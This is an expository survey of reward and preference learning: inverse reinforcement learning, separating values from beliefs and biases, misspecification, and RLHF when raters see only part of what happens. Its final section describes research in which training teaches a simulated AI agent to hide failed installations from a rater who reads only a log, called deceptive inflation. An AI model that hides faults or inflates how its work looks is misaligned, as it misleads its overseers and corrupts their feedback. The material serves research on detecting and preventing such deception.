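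Without it, the unknowns far outnumber the data. With 10 states and 3 actions, the policy still supplies 20 numbers. An anchor in each state leaves 20 unknown rewards, which is exactly as many. But the agent's beliefs add nine free probabilities for each of the 30 combinations of state and action, or 270 in all, and the discount factor makes 291 unknowns. (Rawat and Rust's formula gives 321, because it counts a tenth probability for each combination, although that one follows from the other nine.)

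A single choice is enough to show the problem. Tate can drive to work by a shortcut, which costs her 1 if it is open and 10 if it is blocked, or by a road that always costs 4. She takes the road every day. If she thinks the shortcut is blocked with probability $q$, she expects it to cost $1 + 9q$, which is more than 4 when $q$ is above one third. Or she may know that the shortcut is open and dislike it, perhaps because it is narrow and dark, by more than 3. If $d$ is the strength of her dislike, her choice shows only that

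$$9q + d > 3$$

Suppose that Tate in fact has no dislike of the shortcut but thinks it is blocked half the time, so she expects it to cost 5.5. Her neighbour Upton has the same choice of routes and knows that the shortcut is open, but dislikes it by 4.5, so it costs him 5.5 too. The observer could try several changes:

| Change | Tate | Upton |
|---|---|---|
| The road costs 5 | Road | Road |
| The road costs 6 | Shortcut | Shortcut |
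| A reliable sign shows that the shortcut is open | Shortcut | Road |
| A blockage costs 4 instead of 10 | Shortcut | Road |

The observer cannot tell the two drivers apart by changing the cost of the road, because both compare that cost with 5.5. The sign separates them because it removes Tate's doubt but leaves Upton's dislike unchanged. Lowering the cost of a blockage also works, since it matters only to a driver who expects blockages. The observer could also offer to tell them in advance, for a fee, whether the shortcut is open. Tate would pay up to 1.5 a day for this, and Upton would pay nothing.

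With the sign and a toll on the road, the observer can measure both quantities for any driver. When the sign shows that the shortcut is open, the driver switches to it once the road costs more than $1 + d$. Without the sign, the driver switches once the road costs more than $1 + 9q + d$. Tate switches at 1 with the sign and at 5.5 without it, and dividing the difference by 9 gives her belief, 50 percent. The method assumes that drivers trust the sign and that the sign doesn't change how much they like the shortcut.

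Watching Tate's ordinary trips for longer would not help, and making more of them might not correct her own beliefs either. If the shortcut is really blocked one day in ten, she could go on believing it is blocked one day in two, because she never drives that way. This is one reason to doubt the assumption of rational expectations even for people with long experience of a task.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known rewards

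An observer who already knows the reward can infer the beliefs instead. Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) did this for professional tennis players in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*. As Rawat and Rust explain, a server plausibly earns a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. The states are the possible scores, and the actions are the serve directions. The researchers also restricted the form the beliefs could take, which let them recover what servers believed about how each direction affected their chance of winning. They argue that distorted beliefs explain why servers did not play optimally.

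The assumption about the reward is easier to defend for professional tennis than for most activities, but the conclusion depends on it. If a player avoided wide serves because they hurt his shoulder, an analyst using this method would conclude that he underrated them.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a more general method in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* It uses tasks with known rewards to learn what a person believes each action does, then uses those beliefs to infer unknown rewards in new tasks. To learn the beliefs, the program computes the softmax policy that a candidate set implies for each known task, and adjusts the set to make the person's recorded actions as probable as possible.

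One known task is usually too few to identify a person's beliefs. If the observer only sees someone steering towards one target, the best-fitting belief may be that every button takes them straight to it. With several targets, the same beliefs have to explain why the person pressed different buttons for each. Reddy and colleagues tried a second constraint, which assumes that people may be wrong about which action does what but expect only results that some real action could produce.

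In one simulation, a user moved around a grid of 49 squares with mixed-up controls, so that pressing "left" might move them down. A standard method learned the wrong reward because it assumed that the user knew the controls. When Reddy and colleagues first inferred the user's beliefs and gave them to the same method, it learned an accurate reward. In another simulation, the user steered as if objects had no inertia, and Reddy and colleagues' program recovered exactly that belief.

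Reddy and colleagues also compared their method with joint estimation, which infers the reward and the beliefs at once. This builds on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016), in which Herman, Gindele and colleagues estimated the reward together with the real dynamics so that they would need less data. Their model includes the demonstrator's beliefs, but according to Reddy and colleagues, their algorithm and experiments keep these equal to the real dynamics. Reddy and colleagues removed that constraint, and the resulting version did better than chance on the grid but much worse than learning the beliefs first from known tasks. The likely reason is the ambiguity in Tate's case.

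Reddy and colleagues then tested their method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The program searched 100 random combinations of the game's seven physics settings for the one under which the players' flying would have been closest to optimal. The best match was a slower game than the real one. Players often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity.

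The researchers used this result to help the players. Whenever a player fired a thruster, the program computed where the player would expect the craft to go in the slower game, then fired whichever thrusters would actually take it there. Each player played 45 rounds with this help and 45 without. With help, they landed successfully much more often and crashed much less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions was 2.75 without help and 5.25 with it.

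These results show that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which could have made landing easier whatever the players believed. Acting as if the game were slower also doesn't prove that someone thinks it is. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may understand the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding.

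### Predictions in a new environment

An observer can misjudge both an agent's reward and her beliefs in a way that fits every choice seen so far but gives wrong predictions when the environment changes. Suppose an observer knows that the shortcut is blocked one day in ten, assumes that Tate knows this too, and finds that she switches to it once the road costs more than 5.5. The shortcut costs 1.9 on average, so the observer concludes that she dislikes it by 3.6. This correctly predicts her response to any toll on the road. But if the city puts up a sign that shows when the shortcut is open, the observer will expect her to stay on the road even on open days, because the shortcut's cost of 1 plus the inferred dislike of 3.6 is more than the road's cost of 4. She will instead take the shortcut whenever it is open, which is nine days in ten.

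Rawat and Rust warn of a similar failure in self-driving cars. If engineers infer a reward from city driving without separating preferences from how city traffic behaves, the car may drive well in the city and badly in the countryside.

Some predictions do not depend on the split. When an observer knows $T$ but not the reward, any two rewards that fit the agent's choices differ only by potential shaping. If a government adds a known tax or subsidy to some actions and $T$ stays the same, both rewards change by the same amounts, so they still differ only by potential shaping and predict the same behaviour. For example, both explanations of Shaw's choices imply that a subsidy of 1 for each replacement would raise the share of worn engines she replaces from 50 to 67 percent, and the share of new ones from 10 to 18 percent. Their predictions for the second-hand engines differed because that change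 altered $T$.

Economists have studied more generally which predictions remain valid when the reward is only partially identified. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that predictions about behaviour and welfare can depend on assumptions such as the choice of anchor, but that important classes of predictions do not.

When the beliefs are also unknown, even a known payment can be a problem if its value depends on them. A toll on the road avoids this problem, because Tate and Upton both know that they will pay it if they take the road. But the value of a payment of 6 to anyone who gets stuck in the shortcut depends on how likely the driver thinks a blockage is. This payment has the same effect as the lower blockage cost in the table, so it would persuade Tate to take the shortcut but not Upton.

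An observer who knows only that Tate takes the road when it costs 4 can be certain that she will also take it when it costs 3, because every combination of $q$ and $d$ that explains her choice makes the shortcut cost more than 4 to her. If the road's cost rises to 6, the observer can't tell whether she will switch, because she would under some of those combinations but not under others.

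## Learning human values when the way people reason is unknown

In earlier sections the agent did what was best given its beliefs, apart from random errors. People also make systematic errors, such as putting off work they want to finish or giving in to temptations they meant to resist. To learn what someone values, an observer then also has to infer the person's beliefs and the procedure that turns values and beliefs into action.

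*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work, but an observer who allows only for random errors can't tell whether she did that or overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

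### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the person's way of reasoning as a function called a planner. The planner $p$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy:

$$\pi = p(R)$$

The planner $p$ describes everything about how the person reasons, including false beliefs and biases. The observer knows the policy and has to find the planner and the reward.

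Any reward function can explain any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns that policy. Suppose Vance carries an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. All of these pairs fit his behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks the best action | Staying dry is good, and carrying an umbrella is a slight nuisance |
| Greedy: picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Vance does in each kind of weather, 0 for anything else |
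| Anti-greedy: picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Vance does, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent: returns Vance's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Picks the worst action | Getting wet is good, and carrying an umbrella is a slight pleasure |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle pairs degenerate. The greedy pair resembles the trivial reward in the previous section, which also described an agent that never needs to look ahead. All five pairs predict the same behaviour, but a machine trying to help Vance would act differently depending on which pair it used. With the first it would offer him an umbrella, and with the last it would hide his umbrella when it rained.

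A second environment helped identify Shaw's costs because we assumed that she followed the softmax rule in both. It would not help here, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and each pair reproduces all of that behaviour.

### Whether simplicity selects the right pair

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A common prior based on this measure halves a pair's probability for each extra bit of program.

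A program that generates a planner and a reward needs only a little more code to apply the planner to the reward and produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are not much more complex than the policy, so they are close to the simplest possible. The indifferent pair is a copy of the policy with a reward of zero attached, and the greedy pair adds a short search for the highest reward.

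How much code counts as "a little" depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the symbol 0 stands for Vance's true planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, have short programs. This seems a mild requirement, but they don't say how short, and what makes a language reasonable is a long-standing open question. Small differences in length could matter, because if the true pair were 50 bits shorter than a degenerate one, it would be about $10^{15}$ times as probable under the prior.

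Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the true pair to be more complex than the degenerate ones, which they argue for but present as a conjecture. A realistic planner has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person, so any particular split into planner and reward seems to contain information that the policy does not.

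The conjecture could be false. If Vance's brain chooses actions by planning towards something like a reward, the shortest description of his behaviour might contain that planner and that reward. The true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, or simpler.

The result about the negated pair does not depend on this conjecture. Searching for the worst action takes no more code than searching for the best, so reversing both the planner and the reward hardly changes the length of the program. The observer therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether Vance wants to stay dry or get wet.

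Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length doesn't penalise the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy. The greedy pair is slower because it has to check the policy once for every possible action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show how to speed it up if planners can read the reward's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

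They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that behaviour cannot confirm. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### Why unlimited data is not enough

Christiano had made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this version of the problem wide open, and real observers have far less data and computing power.

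If a machine only has to perform as well as a person, a more accurate model of the person's behaviour is always better. But a perfectly accurate model includes the person's mistakes, so a machine that followed it would repeat them. To outperform the person, the machine needs a model of error that specifies which parts of the behaviour to discard. If Tate avoids the shortcut because she overestimates the risk of a blockage, a good navigation system should send her down the shortcut anyway, but not if she avoids it because she finds it unpleasant. The observer cannot choose between error models by their accuracy, because the table already predicts everything she will do.

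The table also contains what she would say if asked why she avoids the shortcut. Her answer is useful only if the observer assumes that she understands and reports her reasons correctly, which is another assumption about how she reasons.

Christiano accepts that simple error models can work in narrow domains where people are roughly rational, such as driving. He doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. He thinks describing how people depart from rationality is probably no easier than describing all of their behaviour. This is a judgement about difficulty, not a proof, but the point about accuracy holds however good the data are.

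Evidence about an agent's internal reasoning might help an observer infer its reward. In an example by Armstrong and Mindermann, a poker player named Alice holds a hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, has the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. Both combinations of belief and reward explain her call. The steps of her reasoning could show which explanation is right, but only if the observer knows what each step refers to.

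### How a wrong model distorts the reward

In practice, researchers choose a model of how people decide and hope it is close enough. A mismatch between the model and how people really decide is called misspecification. *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) gives several examples of the errors it can cause. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they wanted a walk. If someone cannot take an action that the observer thinks is available, the observer may infer that they strongly dislike it.

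Steinhardt and Evans also simulate inferring how much a woman values finishing a tedious task when she has nine days to do it and does it on the last. The work has a cost of 1. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because finishing late is slightly worse. After she has waited six days, a model that allows only random errors assigns a very high probability to her valuing finishing at less than 1. When she does the task on day nine, the model fits all her choices with a high level of randomness, and its estimate returns almost to where it started. A model that allows for procrastination never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

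A model can predict behaviour accurately and still contain such mistakes. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring tasks correctly predicts 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal but gets a few details wrong may predict fewer days correctly, so a researcher who selects models by accuracy could choose the wrong reward.

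In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which mismatches are harmless. They first asked when the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. If the observer assumes that people always act optimally, no mismatch is harmless. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead makes some mismatches harmless. This is a softmax rule in which each action's value is calculated as though the person will act optimally afterwards. Under this assumption, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the best action in every state is also the one the person takes most often. The woman with the tedious task violates this condition, since she waits on eight days when working would be better.

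Skalse and Abate also considered a stricter standard, under which the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, not just identify the best ones. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality still meets this standard if it misestimates how random people's choices are, but not if it makes any other error.

None of the standard models guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that even small errors in these can lead to very different rewards. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that the rewards would be similar. The 2024 paper uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. However small the error in the discount factor or the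 transition probabilities, the inferred reward can be at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which they consider very large.

Potential shaping explains how this can happen. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the person's is 0.91. The observer could infer a reward that includes a penalty of 900 for entering a certain car park and a bonus of 1,000 on the next step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus is worth 900 on entry and cancels the penalty, so this reward fits the behaviour as well as one without the penalty and bonus. At 0.91, the bonus is worth 910, and every visit to the car park gains 10. If the person's real rewards are around 1, a machine that maximised the inferred reward with a discount factor of 0.91 would spend its time visiting the car park.

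Small errors in the observed policy can be just as harmful. Under the softmax rule, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee chooses tea 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent of the time. The policies are almost identical, but the distance between the rewards is 1, because it ignores how strong the preferences are. Mistaking one person for the other does little harm if they really care so little, but more if they care a lot and choose badly.

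These results describe the worst case, where any reward function is allowed, including ones few researchers would accept, such as one with a bonus of 1,000 for a car park. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards could remove some of the problems, provided the true reward is still among them. For example, if only one transition has any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are optimal, so an error in it may be harmless.

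### Models with particular biases

One way to reduce misspecification is to build known biases into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is $d$ steps away has its value multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

where a higher $k$ means more impatience. Unlike a constant discount factor, this can make people change their minds as a reward gets closer.

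Suppose Webb, with $k=1$, values a meal at a vegetarian café at 18 and a doughnut at 10. The café is five steps away, and she passes the doughnut shop after three. At the start the café is worth $18/6 = 3$ to her and the doughnut $10/4 = 2.5$, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the café, still two steps away, is worth $18/3 = 6$, so she goes into the doughnut shop.

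Evans and colleagues call this kind of agent naive because it does not foresee its own change of mind, as a sophisticated agent would. If Webb were sophisticated and could avoid the shop by walking one extra step, she would take the longer way, because the café would be worth $18/7 \approx 2.6$ by that route, still more than the doughnut.

Evans and colleagues' program uses Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of utilities, beliefs about which places are open, levels of impatience and randomness, and types of agent (naive, sophisticated or with no discounting). Often several combinations fit the same behaviour. Someone who takes the long way to the café may be avoiding temptation, or may have been heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed.

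They compared the program's inferences with those of people who saw the same paths. A group of 120 people who knew that the agent had accurate beliefs and had previously chosen the café gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Other participants, without this information, wrote their own explanations. The three most plausible kinds of explanation were the same for these participants and the program, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

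In the last experiment, 50 people saw an agent choose doughnuts twice and the café once. Of these, 54 percent inferred that the agent preferred the café, and the program gave that preference a probability of 59 percent. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts. The comparison is weak evidence, because the margin of error on the 54 percent was 7 points, so people may have been evenly split. People's judgements could also be wrong, even if the program matches them. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such programs.

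If the observer knows what kind of error someone makes, the error can even help reveal their values. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whatever the rewards near it are worth, so the observer can't learn anything about those rewards from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one is larger.

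### How people infer beliefs and desires together

Researchers can study the normative assumptions that people share by experiment. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed participants animations of a student looking for lunch. There are three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and round a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then goes back to the Korean one.

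Participants inferred that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck, although it never appeared. Baker and colleagues reproduced these judgements with a POMDP in which walking has a small cost, the student learns only from what he can see, and he usually takes the best action given his beliefs. Their program starts with roughly uniform priors over his tastes and his initial beliefs, then updates both together from his path.

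The path alone leaves some ambiguity, as Tate's choice of road did. He might have a strong preference and a faint hope, or a mild preference and a confident expectation, and either would explain his walk equally well. The priors and the details of the route determine how much weight each explanation gets.

Sixteen participants rated the agent's desires and beliefs in 73 scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 participants knew the agent's preferences and had to infer from his path where three food carts were. The table gives the correlation between participants' average judgements and the predictions of four models:

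| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Leaving either uncertainty or the cost of walking out of the model made the predictions worse for both desires and beliefs. This supports the idea that people infer desires and beliefs together and assume that others act efficiently. A simple rule based on the direction of movement matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model, but did much worse on the other two tasks.

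These correlations measure how well the model predicts participants' judgements, not how accurate those judgements were, because the animated student had no real beliefs or desires. Baker and colleagues also left out five scenarios in which the student's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent, so the results are weak evidence of how people interpret errors. They suggest that the assumption of efficiency may be roughly right for walking towards food, but people may wrongly extend it to situations in which others plan badly.

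### Learning the bias from data

An observer who does not know which biases a person has could try to learn how the person plans. Shah and colleagues tested this with simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were impatient, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged how often their moves would fail. Each type also had a version that chose partly at random. A neural network modelled the agent's planning by taking a grid and a reward and predicting the agent's actions.

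Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, Shah and colleagues had to add assumptions. They assumed throughout that an agent plans the same way in similar environments. This still allows the negated pair, so they tried two further assumptions. One was that the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks and can learn the planner from those, much as Reddy and colleagues learned beliefs about controls. The other was that the agent is close to optimal. Under this second assumption, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the agent's behaviour.

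They scored each method by how much of the maximum possible reward a perfect planner would earn if it used the inferred reward. Averaged over 12 types of agent, the scores were:

| Method | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the agent is optimal | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner and rewards, starting near optimal | 86% |
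| Learn the planner and rewards from a random start | 3% |

The method with the random start was bad at finding rewards but good at predicting actions. For the optimal agent, it predicted 72 percent of actions correctly in new grids, compared with 64 percent for the method that started near optimal. Choosing the method with better predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one with useless rewards, which is the problem Christiano described.

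Using a neural network also reduced the reward obtained when the agent was optimal. An exact planning algorithm led to 98 percent of the maximum reward, while the network trained on known rewards led to 87 percent. Shah and colleagues concluded that such losses outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, but their full results are more favourable to learning. The exact algorithm did better for all six types of agent that didn't choose at random, including the biased ones, but it did so badly for some of the others that its average over all 12 types was only 72 percent.

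All the agents were simulated, and the method that used known rewards learned from 7,000 examples. Real people may also have different biases in different tasks. If so, a planner learned from tasks where their rewards are known could lead to wrong inferences about their values in other tasks.

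## Learning from human feedback when people see only part of what happened

An observer can also ask people to compare outcomes instead of inferring their values from their behaviour. In preference-based reward learning, a person sees two outputs of an AI system, such as two answers or two clips of a robot, and says which is better. A program fits a reward function to many of these comparisons, and developers then train the system to earn a high reward. Developers have used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

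Let the return $G(s)$ be the total reward of a whole sequence of states $s$. The usual model of the rater is the softmax rule for two options, in which the rater prefers $s$ to $s'$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(G(s)-G(s'))}}$$

where a higher $\beta$ means less random choices. If raters see everything and the observer knows $\beta$, unlimited comparisons reveal the difference between any two returns. They therefore determine all the returns up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

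Raters often see only part of what an assistant does, because it may read web pages or run commands in the background, or produce more than anyone has time to check. Their choices then also depend on what they believe about the rest.

### The belief matrix

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees only a sequence of observations $o$, such as a log file. The rater gives each possible sequence of states a probability $B(s \mid o)$. These probabilities form a matrix $B$, with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of states. The rater values an observation at its expected return,

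$$(BG)(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\,G(s)$$

and chooses between observations by the softmax rule, using these values in place of the true returns. The beliefs can be any probabilities, whether or not they come from Bayes' rule.

Suppose a system reports "done" both when it finishes a task cleanly, which is worth 10 to the rater, and when it leaves a hidden fault, which is worth −10. It reports "not started" when it does nothing, which is worth 0. A rater who thinks a clean finish is 90 percent likely values "done" at $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, she prefers "done" to "not started" 69 percent of the time.

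An observer who knows $\beta$ can work back from 69 percent to the value of 8. But if $x$ is the value of a clean finish and $y$ the value of a hidden fault, every pair with

$$0.9x + 0.1y = 8$$

predicts the same choices. Values of 8 and 8 fit as well as 10 and −10, although they describe someone who doesn't mind hidden faults at all.

The kernel of $B$ consists of the changes to $G$ that leave $BG$ the same for every observation. Here, lowering the value of a clean finish by 1 and raising that of a hidden fault by 9 leaves $BG$ the same, and doing this twice turns 10 and −10 into 8 and 8. Lang and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the return function up to a constant and an element of the kernel that some reward function could produce. Unlike potential shaping, this ambiguity can change which policy is best. If avoiding faults takes an effort of 3, it is worthwhile under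 the rater's true values but not under values of 8 and 8.

All this assumes that the observer knows the rater is 90 percent confident. An observer who wrongly thinks she is 60 percent confident will look for values with $0.6x + 0.4y = 8$. The true values give 2 in this formula, so the observer will rule them out. What the observer infers instead depends on what else they assume:

| Further assumption | Clean finish and hidden fault, using 90% | Clean finish and hidden fault, using 60% |
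|---|---|---|
| A clean finish is worth 10 | 10 and −10 | 10 and 5 |
| A hidden fault is worth −10 | 10 and −10 | 20 and −10 |
| A fault is as bad as a clean finish is good | 10 and −10 | 40 and −40 |

In the first row, the wrong belief leads the observer to conclude that the rater prefers work with a hidden fault to no work at all.

### Treating a partial view as a complete one

Standard RLHF has no belief matrix. It treats the rater's judgement of a report as a judgement of what really happened, so it would assign a value of 8 to both a clean finish and a hidden fault. Lang and colleagues show that if a given state always produces the same observation, standard RLHF with unlimited data favours the policies that look best to the rater. If a favoured policy is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not look best to the rater, the favoured policy must have at least one of two failings.

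In deceptive inflation, a policy looks better than the truly best policy and leads the rater to overestimate its results more than those of the best policy. For example, work with a hidden fault might be worth −10 but look worth 8. If clean work takes an effort of 3, it looks worth only 5, so training favours the faulty work.

The other failing is overjustification, in which the policy makes good work more visible but makes the results worse. Suppose a clean finish is worth 10 to the rater but looks like 8. The system can attach a full record that proves the work is clean, but having to read it reduces the value to the rater by 1. Clean work with the record is then worth 9 and looks like 9. Because 9 looks better than 8, training favours adding the record, although the rater would be better off without it.

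Lang and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated agent that installs two pieces of software while the rater sees only a log. In one version, a failed second installation costs 5 if the log shows it and 6 if the agent hides it. If the second installation isn't in the log, the rater suspects a hidden failure with probability $p$ and otherwise assumes that the agent did not try it. To the rater, a hidden failure therefore has an expected cost of $6p$, which is less than 5 unless $p$ is above 83 percent. When they varied the rater's suspicion and the penalty for hiding, the trained agent switched between hiding failures and showing them exactly where the theory predicted.

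Greater suspicion causes a different problem. If the second installation has only a one in ten chance of success, the agent should skip it. But a rater who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure will penalise an agent that skips it. Training then favours attempting the installation and leaving any errors visible, which is a form of overjustification.

The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is would disappear if the rater knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly. A rater who knew that the system always left a hidden fault would value its "done" at −10. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

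### Using what the rater believes

Developers who know the belief matrix can use it when they fit the reward function. How much this helps depends on how much ambiguity remains.

Reports that leave the rater with different beliefs can remove the ambiguity. Suppose some reports include a weak test result that leaves her 50 percent confident of a clean finish. She values these reports at 0, so $0.5x + 0.5y = 0$. Solving this together with the equation for "done" gives the true values of 10 and −10.

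Another report that shows the same fault could also help, because a reward function gives a state the same reward wherever it occurs. But if the rater also minds the concealment, a hidden fault is a different state from a visible one, and the hidden fault's value remains unknown. A similar ambiguity remains in the software example. If the second installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent had arranged to hide any errors. The rater's choices therefore fit a reward function that gives an enormous bonus for succeeding after arranging to hide errors, provided it lowers the value of an ordinary success to compensate.

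Developers would know the rater's beliefs only approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the belief matrix causes an error in the inferred returns that is at most proportional to it. The constant of proportionality can be large when the rater's beliefs are similar across observations. For example, suppose the observer thinks that "done" leaves the rater 85 percent confident, when the true figure is 90. If the other report leaves her 50 percent confident, the inferred values are 11.4 and −11.4. If it leaves her 99 percent confident, they are 9.9 and −2.9, which greatly understates how much she minds a hidden fault.

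They also compared standard RLHF with a version that uses the belief matrix in four simulated cases. The standard method never found the best policy. The belief-aware version found it in both cases where no ambiguity remained and in one of the two where some did, though they attribute that last success to luck. The tests were small, and the program was given the simulated raters' exact beliefs. In another example, even with the beliefs known, some reward functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

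### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a rater's belief by how strongly the rater thinks each of a set of features is present, since nobody assigns a probability to every sequence of states a computer could go through. The paper cites an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who know that these raters believed the hand was holding the ball can reward grasping instead of hovering in front of it.

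In this model, the value of an output is the sum of its features' strengths, each multiplied by how much the rater likes that feature. The rater's feedback is the same sum, but uses the strengths the rater believes the features have. If developers know both the true and believed strengths, they can work out the value of every possible output from the feedback, as long as the rater's beliefs about the outputs the rater saw are varied enough. They are varied enough if the true feature strengths of any possible output are a weighted combination of the believed feature strengths of those outputs.

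Lang and Forré illustrate this with a rater who evaluates code and misses a security hole. If she never notices any holes, her feedback contains no information about how much she minds them, so even a reward function that favours holes would fit it perfectly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she scores valid code 2, even when it has a hole she missed, but scores similar code −6 when she spots the hole. The difference shows that a hole is worth −8 to her, and developers can apply that value to the holes she missed.

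Developers don't know exactly which features a rater thinks in terms of. Lang and Forré prove that developers can use a substitute model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true model allows. The substitute must also leave no ambiguity of its own. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the true one but may also leave more ambiguity.

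They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model. Other researchers have found that simple linear maps can translate such representations into concepts people understand, which makes the idea more plausible. But the model would have to represent both what an output really does and what a rater would think it does. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave testing the proposal to future work.

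### Reconstructing beliefs with an approximate model

The learning program may not have access to the true state either. In a conversation, for example, it has a user's words but not the user's goal. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a program that learns a POMDP from recorded observations and actions. The program uses this model to reconstruct a belief about the state at every step, then uses those beliefs to fit a reward function to people's comparisons.

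Their method allows for errors in the program's model of the world, but not in the rater's beliefs. They assume that people's preferences follow the expected rewards under the beliefs that the true POMDP would give. A rater who is 90 percent confident when the evidence supports only 60 percent violates this assumption.

Each reconstructed belief depends on the one before, so errors can build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error stays bounded if the system forgets its past quickly enough. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the distributions of the next state from any two starting states, and $\kappa_\Phi$ the smallest overlap between the distributions of observations in any two states. An overlap of 1 means that two distributions are identical, and 0 means that they have nothing in common. The condition is

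$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

and the expected belief error is then at most $1/(1-\alpha)$ times a bound on the error that the inexact model adds in one step. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, for instance, errors at most double.

The condition is demanding. If $\kappa_\Phi$ is 0.5, $\kappa_P$ has to be above 0.6, so the system's next state can depend only weakly on its current one. A hidden fault that stays until someone repairs it breaks the condition, because a faulty system remains faulty and a clean one mostly remains clean. The method might still work in such cases, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

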